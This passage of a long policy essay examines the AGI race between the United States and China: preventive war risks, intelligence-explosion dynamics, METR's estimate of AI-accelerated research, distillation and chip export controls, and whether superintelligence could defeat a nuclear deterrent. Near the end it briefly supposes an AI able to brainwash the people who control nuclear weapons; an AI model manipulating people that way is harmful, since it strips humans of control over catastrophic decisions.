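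Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, are less worried. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applies this framework to AGI. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for thinking so: many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, attackers can't be sure of destroying a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless.

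According to the RAND report, as quoted in *Import AI*, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It is more likely still if they also expect rapid change and think the first country's advantage will last. These are nearly the same beliefs that make people want to race. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a problem for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would work only until the technology became impressive enough. Politicians who say that second place is permanent may be giving a rival a reason for war.

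Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows that it works and may expect to win easily, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. But then the most likely attacker is the leader, and its attack would win the race rather than stop anyone from winning, as in Bostrom's scenario.

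### A sprint instead of a standoff

A government that fears losing might also rush to deploy its own AGI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article arguing that the first-mover advantage of AGI "transforms the equilibrium from a stalemate into a sprint". Under nuclear deterrence, neither side gains by going first. But if the first country to deploy AGI wins everything, each has a reason to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear their rival's success more.

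The threat of sabotage could speed up the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack. Its engineers would have a reason to finish before anyone noticed, and to skip tests that might reveal the project.

The article goes too far, though, when it says that states can rationally ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it. If hurrying raises the chance that a government's own people will die, the government has to count that risk even if foreigners would die too. The winner-takes-all comparison also leaves out sabotage and negotiation, which countries can choose instead of racing.

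### Open or fortified data centres

The two camps give opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to remain vulnerable, so that each country can stop the other. Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and defend them, so that no single attack can disable a country's AI. He would combine this with promises not to attack, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling badly behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

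They disagree because they have different expectations about how suddenly power will shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gains a comprehensive advantage. If he is right, fortified data centres are no more threatening than fortified airbases, and they make a surprise attack less tempting. But if a sudden leap is possible, fortification itself creates a commitment problem, because a rival that could stop the project today but not next year has a reason to attack before the defences are finished.

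### Taiwan's chip factories

A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI could act against Taiwan, as Triolo feared, instead of attacking the United States. A blockade would interrupt the supply of advanced chips, and because China already claims the island, it could describe the blockade as part of an older dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

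However, a blockade would be a slow way to stop a project that is about to succeed. It would cut off the supply of new chips but leave American companies with those they had already installed. China would therefore have to act early, when the evidence of danger was weakest. It would also lose many of its own imports, though it has less to lose now that American export controls deny it the most advanced AI chips.

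The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwan, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona. This makes American AI safer from a blockade in the long run. But until the new factories can replace the old ones, it also gives Beijing a reason to think its leverage is running out.

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI projects. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. Governments that would never start a war over a training run might then treat the other side's data centres as ordinary military targets.

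## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink?

Rivals have much less reason to attack a leader they expect to catch up with. Whether they can catch up depends on how far AI speeds up its own development, and on how much of that speed-up followers share. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy paper that treats this question as one of five big unknowns for American policy. If one country can gain a decisive lead and keep it, RAND thinks acting alone may be sensible. If the technology spreads too easily, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the world.

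### The feedback condition

Chip factories take years to build, so the quickest intelligence explosion would come from improving software alone. Researchers at Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's work, have studied this possibility in the most detail. They measure software efficiency, which is how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs looking for the next improvement, which is usually harder to find.

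If each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubles software efficiency, progress accelerates even if the company never buys another chip. If efficiency less than doubles, each round of improvement takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades.

Suppose a company's AI researchers do one unit of research a month, and 12 units have gone into its software so far. They need 12 months to double the total. If that doubling triples the software's efficiency, the same chips then do three units a month, and the next doubling, which takes 24 units, needs eight months. If efficiency rises by half instead, the next doubling takes 16 months.

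| Round | Research needed | Time if each round triples efficiency | Time if each round raises efficiency by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 units | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 units | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 48 units | 5.3 months | 21.3 months |

The software becomes 27 times as efficient after about two years in the first case, and 3.4 times as efficient after about four years in the second. If efficiency exactly doubled in each round, every round would take 12 months.

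The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the mathematics behind this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and falls below it when researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *L* is the company's computing power multiplied by *A*. With computing power fixed, efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). Growth is faster than exponential when that exponent is above 1, which means *λ* is greater than *β*. This requires the benefit of extra research labour to outweigh the increasing difficulty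 of finding ideas.

Forethought usually uses the ratio *λ*/*β*, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated that the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 when AI first takes over AI research, with a central estimate of 1.2. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their range includes both columns of the table, so a small error in measuring the ratio could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

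### How short a round can get

If efficiency kept tripling forever, all the rounds, including the first, would take a total of 36 months, by which time efficiency would in theory be infinite. Nobody expects that, and Ord thinks even approaching it is harder than most models imply. AI has to design, train and test an improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. It can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print advanced chips. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

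Ord thinks a likely path is for progress to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a very high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit.

During the first of these stages, the leader's advantage in capability grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. In the second, growth is exponential, so the advantage stays constant. In the third, the follower catches up. The leader therefore has its best chance to do something irreversible from late in the first stage until the end of the second. Nobody knows how long that period would last. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous without any explosion, because research that ran steadily at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

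David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that growth would accelerate for long. Rendall and colleagues count his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest cases against an intelligence explosion. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about twenty times over roughly the same period, while the research workforce doubled only about four times. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to fail the feedback condition. (Software may be less generous than chips, and chipmakers' equipment budgets grew too.)

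His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine tenths of a research project instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole project goes only ten times faster. Training runs and large experiments could well be that remaining tenth.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Whether the gains look linear depends on how one measures performance. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent exponentially.

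### Whether research has started to speed up

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

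Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

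Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which bear directly on Thorstad's objection. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

AI may already help researchers more than the twofold figure suggests. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from that figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better software and more training compute, and AI has mainly sped up the software, so software progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doing their own work twice as fast doesn't double their results.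 If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for some uncertainty, she estimates that labour has sped up four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic implies that, on the same assumptions, reaching four times the old pace would require researchers to work 30 to 50 times as fast as they did without AI, even before accounting for ideas becoming scarcer. AI might make that possible, but each doubling of the pace would require a much larger speedup than the last.

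Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

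Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the four releases don't necessarily amount to four generations of progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that the process runs by itself.

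Both of the lab's statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs ever more research labour to keep progress steady, and AI may be supplying it. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up. At Anthropic, AI may already supply more labour than steady progress needs, or Anthropic may measure progress differently.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

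A speed-up at one company increases its lead only if others don't speed up as well. When METR included models from every developer, it found progress 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. That might mean Anthropic's lead is growing. METR also offers two explanations based on measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

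Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that, since 2023, Chinese models had reached each level on its index an average of seven months after American models. The estimated lag varied between four and fourteen months over that period.

More recent figures suggest the performance gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed by 10 to 15 per cent on average over the previous year, then by 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The Chinese company Zhipu had just taken first place in a ranking of coding agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3 per cent. China Daily is state-run and has an obvious interest in reporting good news, but its figure continues the earlier trend.

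The gap between two models' test scores can shrink even if the lag in time doesn't. A leader that scores 98 out of 100 has almost no room to improve, so a follower's score will approach the leader's even if the follower takes as long as before to match each score. The best models also now reach the top of tests more easily. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

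A more serious problem is that these comparisons cover only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds the models Anthropic uses internally.

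Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it for research and releases it in June. A Chinese company releases an equally good one in September. The releases are three months apart, but the Chinese company is eight months behind, or less if it too was using a model it hadn't released. The company with the best internal model gets the most help with building its next one, and outsiders can't see that advantage until months later.

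### How followers catch up

Published research is the easiest way for competitors to catch up. Google, for example, gave its competitors the transformer by publishing it. Leading companies now publish much less about their best methods, but competitors can still learn from a release that an approach works. That knowledge alone helped DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1.

Open weights give followers more to work with. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run, modify and study the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight, and China Daily credits the country's progress partly to a growing group of developers who match DeepSeek's advances. Openness therefore helps Chinese companies keep up with one another, but it helps them less in catching up with the American leaders, which keep the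 weights of their best models private.

Distillation gets around that secrecy because the follower trains on the leading model's answers and doesn't need its weights. It can take thousands of attempts to solve a hard programming problem by trial and error, but the follower can buy a worked solution for a few cents. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

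A follower that depends on distillation can't easily overtake the leader it copies. It has nothing to copy until the leader lets customers use the new model, and the model's answers reveal what it can do but not how the leader trained it. The leader can also ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. It can prevent distillation of its best model by no longer selling it, but it then loses the revenue.

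Spies can reach models before they are released, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief who takes the weights gets a finished model but not the ability to improve it, while one who takes the training methods may be able to build the next model too. Methods are also much easier to carry. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China.

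Companies can get much of the same knowledge legally by hiring their rivals' researchers. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in 2025. Researchers who change employers remember which expensive experiments failed, even if they take no documents, so their new colleagues don't have to repeat them.

All of these routes narrow if AI does most of the research. Rivals can't poach an AI, as Bostrom noted, and a company may make thousands of small improvements that nobody outside hears about. But if those improvements all go into one model, anyone who steals its weights benefits from all of them.

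### What keeps followers behind

Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. In Ord's equation, the number of AI researchers is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If two countries have identical software but one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many AI researchers. Research won't go ten times as fast, because these researchers will duplicate some of one another's work, but they can also run many more experiments. So if the leader has far more computing power, a follower who copies its model catches up only briefly.

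This is why American policy concentrates on chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies found ways to use them. Some smuggled them in, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. Others rented computing power in data centres abroad to train models on Nvidia chips without importing any.

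A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced AI chips remotely. Companies now need an American licence for such chips when they are used in data centres that supply Chinese firms with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its remote access entirely. If Moonshot released a model every year, an American competitor released one every six months, and each release tripled capability, Moonshot would gain ninefold in two years and the competitor 81-fold. If they had started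 level, the competitor's models would then be nine times as capable as Moonshot's.

That would be a large effect for one regulation, but it is the worst case. The rule requires licences and doesn't ban all access. Moonshot might find other suppliers, and Chinese companies with more chips of their own would suffer less. A company that can't run its own experiments also has more reason to distil or steal the results of someone else's. Over time, the rule gives Chinese customers another reason to buy chips from Huawei, and those sales help Huawei make better ones. Stewart notes that China remains more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, so the controls may still work for several years. RAND lists how much such controls can hold back a rival as another of its five unknowns.

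### What to look for by the end of 2028

As research speeds up, a follower must shorten its time lag just to keep the capability gap from growing. At four times the old pace, a seven-month lag would have to fall to less than two months.

If evaluators with METR's kind of access found in 2028 that research at the leading companies was running at four times its old pace, and Chinese developers still took seven months to match each new model, the lead in capability would be growing fast, as believers in a decisive advantage expect. If the lag had instead fallen to a month or two, copying would have kept up with self-improvement, which would support people who think the race has no finish line. They would also gain support if most companies found what Google DeepMind reported in October, that AI was doing more and more of the work while progress continued at the same rate.

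The chip rule will complicate the comparison. If Chinese companies fall further behind after November 2026, the reason may be a shortage of chips rather than American software improving itself faster. Comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would help separate the two causes, because all three can buy large numbers of the best chips. If one of them pulls away from the others without having more computing power, its software is the more likely reason.

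Even clear acceleration wouldn't prove that an explosion was coming. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Those numbers fit both a curve that shoots up to infinity and a much milder one, and nobody can tell the two apart from measurements over a limited period. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. If those times keep falling from months towards days, followers will have less and less chance to copy one improvement before the leader makes the next.

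## Could superintelligence overcome a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear power that falls far behind in AI research still has its weapons. If China could still destroy American cities the day after the United States built a superintelligence, the United States would have gained a great deal but couldn't dictate to China on anything China would risk a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race won't rule the world as long as deterrence holds.

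Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the size of an arsenal matters less than whether part of it would survive. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and about fourteen times as many people, but invading North Korea would still be extremely dangerous. James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

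A nuclear deterrent protects only what a country would risk its cities to defend. If China lost the race but kept its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, its government could probably survive, but it might have to give way over a disputed reef or a shipping lane.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked whether AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, they described three ways a state could prevent a rival from retaliating. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also block the order to retaliate or shoot down the missiles in flight.

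### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the oceans are getting noisier as shipping increases. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, from sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that a country with a large AI lead could afford a dense network of radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites found.

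The United States has come fairly close to this before. From the 1960s to the 1980s its navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But the Soviet Union built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home, behind its own defences. China can do the same. The Pentagon believes that China's submarines now carry longer-range missiles, so they don't have to go as far to threaten the United States. Their crews could also confuse a search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

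Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the task is mostly to pick out a known shape from more satellite images than people can examine. But without advanced technology, a country can hide the trucks in tunnels or under netting, and build decoys that look and move like real ones. The trucks are much more vulnerable in peacetime, when both countries keep them in garrisons, so hiding them works only if somebody gives the order in time.

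### Shooting down missiles

A missile fired from China reaches the United States in about half an hour. In that time, the defender has to detect it, predict its path, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit them while they travel at about twenty times the speed of sound. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) says that the United States has only 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at a single warhead gives about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if their failures are independent. At four per warhead, the United States would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads.

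AI could improve missile tracking and design lighter interceptors. But an attacker can add decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors they waste, or use missiles that change course. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

### Interfering with command systems

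An AI that was very good at hacking might stop a rival from ordering a missile launch by disabling its early-warning systems or blocking its leaders' messages. Winter-Levy considers this the hardest danger to assess. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, so it probably has flaws that nobody has found.

But nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks. An attacker would also struggle to test its malware, because trying it on the real system could look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy thinks hacking might delay retaliation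 long enough to help with the rest of an attack, but doesn't think it would suffice by itself.

### Three warheads

An attacker can combine these methods, so each can sometimes fail, but together they have to stop nearly every warhead. If a country has 600 warheads and the attacker destroys 95 per cent of them before launch, 30 are left. If the attacker's defences then stop 90 per cent of those, three still arrive, and each could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city.

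*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The table below varies the share destroyed in a first strike and assumes that defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each remaining warhead, independently of the others.

| Destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
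| 90% | 62 | 6.2 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 31 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6 | 53% |
| All but one | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroyed 99 per cent of the arsenal would still have an almost even chance of losing a city. If it destroyed 95 per cent, its defences would have to stop more than 99.8 per cent of the remaining warheads to give it a 95 per cent chance of escaping unharmed.

Warheads also tend to survive in groups. Each of China's current missile submarines carries twelve missiles. An attacker that destroyed everything except one fully armed submarine would still face at least twelve warheads, and the same defences would have only a 28 per cent chance of stopping them all.

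But counting all 620 warheads exaggerates China's ability to retaliate at short notice. Kristensen and his colleagues believe that China stores nearly all of them separately from their missiles. Kristensen (2026) suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 might be on missiles at any time. A surprise attack could destroy many of the others in storage or leave them without missiles to carry them. If China could fire only those 34, a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave one or two, which the defences would probably stop.

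China could therefore strengthen its deterrent considerably by keeping more warheads ready to fire. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Without the higher readiness, the extra warheads would only raise the average number that arrive from three to five, on the assumptions of 95 and 90 per cent.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Many academics think a few surviving warheads would make victory meaningless. American governments have long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because they think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Bessent said that nothing else matters once China pulls ahead. A leader who really believed that might accept even the loss of a city to keep China from pulling ahead.

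### Fearon's countermeasures

Fearon thinks it very unlikely that AGI would defeat a well-prepared deterrent. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in a 2025 collection on the AGI race from RAND and Perry World House, he argues that a country without AGI would still have many ways to protect its ability to retaliate. It could isolate its command system further from outside networks if AI threatened to take it over, and find ways to deliver bombs without missiles if AI made missile defences nearly perfect. Russia, worried by American missile defences, has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

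He also doubts that an attacker could ever be confident of success. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces the way a chess program can learn from millions of games. An AI could run simulations instead, but their accuracy would depend on how much it knew about some of the rival's best-kept secrets. Lalwani asks how a president would react to an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that claim, the president would have to order a nuclear attack in which a single mistake could kill millions of Americans.

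Some facts are also unavailable to any intelligence. If a Chinese officer tosses a coin in a closed room to decide where to send a missile truck, an AI in Virginia can't predict the result. But it can still look for the truck afterwards, so randomness does more to delay the truck's discovery than to prevent it.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer, and that AI would help countries deceive one another. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy isn't sure the problem is impossible, but agrees that it is very hard.

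Most of these countermeasures take time. A country can put up netting in days, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI produced a century of military progress in a decade, a new submarine might be obsolete before it first went to sea.

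Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether a country can turn AI into military power faster than its rivals adapt. He adds that the rivals might not notice the danger. They would see a country deploying huge numbers of interceptors, but not a program that found missile trucks in satellite images the country already had. Similarly, when the British were reading German submarines' Enigma messages in the Second World War, the German navy investigated several times and concluded that its codes were safe. But the Allies never knew where every submarine was, and a splendid first strike would require knowing where all of a rival's nuclear weapons are.

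### If weapons become much cheaper

Pimpale makes the most detailed recent case that AI could defeat a deterrent, and he doesn't rely on superintelligence. He thinks the necessary satellites and interceptors are possible with known technology but too expensive. In his example, an attacker can add a missile for $1 million, but the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If interceptors cost $100,000 instead, building defences would make sense. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit by the later 2030s.

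He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. But his example requires a hundredfold cut, because a tenfold cut would only bring the cost of each interceptor down to that of the missile it was meant to stop.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. He examines two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products. If AI did everything else for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to make materials, factory work and components much cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts are worth only a few thousand dollars, because the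 manufacturer has to recover its design and testing costs from a small number of sales. A country that ordered 100,000 interceptors could spread those costs over many more units.

Pimpale's proposal would also take two to five years, by his estimate, after the leader gained a sufficient AI lead. Unless its lag of about seven months grew, China would have AI as capable as the leader had at the start long before the United States finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale replies that the leader's better AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster than the follower could invent the next. That works only if the lead lasts, so his argument about weapons depends on whether AI improves itself faster than others can copy it.

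More accurate missiles might remove a moral obstacle to attacking. Drawing on work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Pimpale argues that greater accuracy would allow much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would make an attack easier to contemplate, but it wouldn't protect the attacker's cities from a submarine that survived the strike.

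### What a superintelligence might invent

Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces "without taking significant casualties". In Situational Awareness, he supports his claim about missile defence with Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. But that rate still lets about three missiles through. Israel could withstand three conventional explosions, but three nuclear ones would be a catastrophe for any country. The United States would also have to protect a continent, whereas Israel is small and had allies helping to defend it.

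Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise warn that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike.

Aschenbrenner also says that these methods don't include entirely new kinds of technology, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance. This is harder to answer than any specific claim about submarines. People in 1900 couldn't have listed the ways to defend a city against an atomic bomb, because they didn't know one was possible. If superintelligence is as far beyond people as its name implies, people's list of countermeasures may be just as incomplete.

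Fearon replies that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research, by force if necessary. There would be no point in racing for such power, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He compares arguments that assume this much power to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He concedes that he has no countermeasure against an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons.

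This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a deterrent would survive. Physics permits a great deal that engineers haven't yet achieved, so a government can't rule out an unknown weapon. But even if a superintelligence cut the design work to almost nothing, the leader would still have to build the weapon, deploy it, and be confident that it would work against every submarine at once.

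### When governments only fear that it is possible

Fear of a disarming first strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. Suppose Chinese radar shows incoming missiles, and officers think there is a one in ten chance that the attack is real. If China's leaders trust their submarines to survive, they can wait to see whether anything explodes. If they think an attack would destroy all their nuclear forces, waiting carries a one in ten chance of losing the ability to retaliate. They may launch at once, with a nine in ten chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

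A false alarm nearly caused a nuclear launch in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. An officer who believed that a rival's AI could disarm his country with a few well-aimed weapons would have less reason to be reassured by a small number.

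In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect this fear to push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert and make them take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who studies military technology, thinks countries less confident in their second strike are also more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, so that a crisis could escalate at machine speed. Keeping a person in charge may not prevent this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) warns that AI could corrupt the information that person relies on.

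The obvious ways to protect a deterrent also create risks. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often. Letting local commanders fire without orders from the capital makes a decapitating attack less useful, but one of them might fire without good reason. China's leaders have so far preferred to keep control. Kristensen and colleagues think that Xi Jinping's purge of officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads over to the military under normal circumstances. If he came to fear an American first strike, he would have to trust its officers with many more warheads.

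Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites the nuclear expert Tong Zhao, who writes that China's recent nuclear build-up came largely from its leaders' belief that perceived weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. American claims that superintelligence will make China's deterrent useless are likely to strengthen that belief, whether or not they are true. But China may have less reason to panic in a crisis if it responds by making its forces harder to destroy, for instance by sending more submarines to sea, and does not put them on hair-trigger alert.

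### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was once the only country with the atomic bomb, a weapon that looked decisive. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence to that period.

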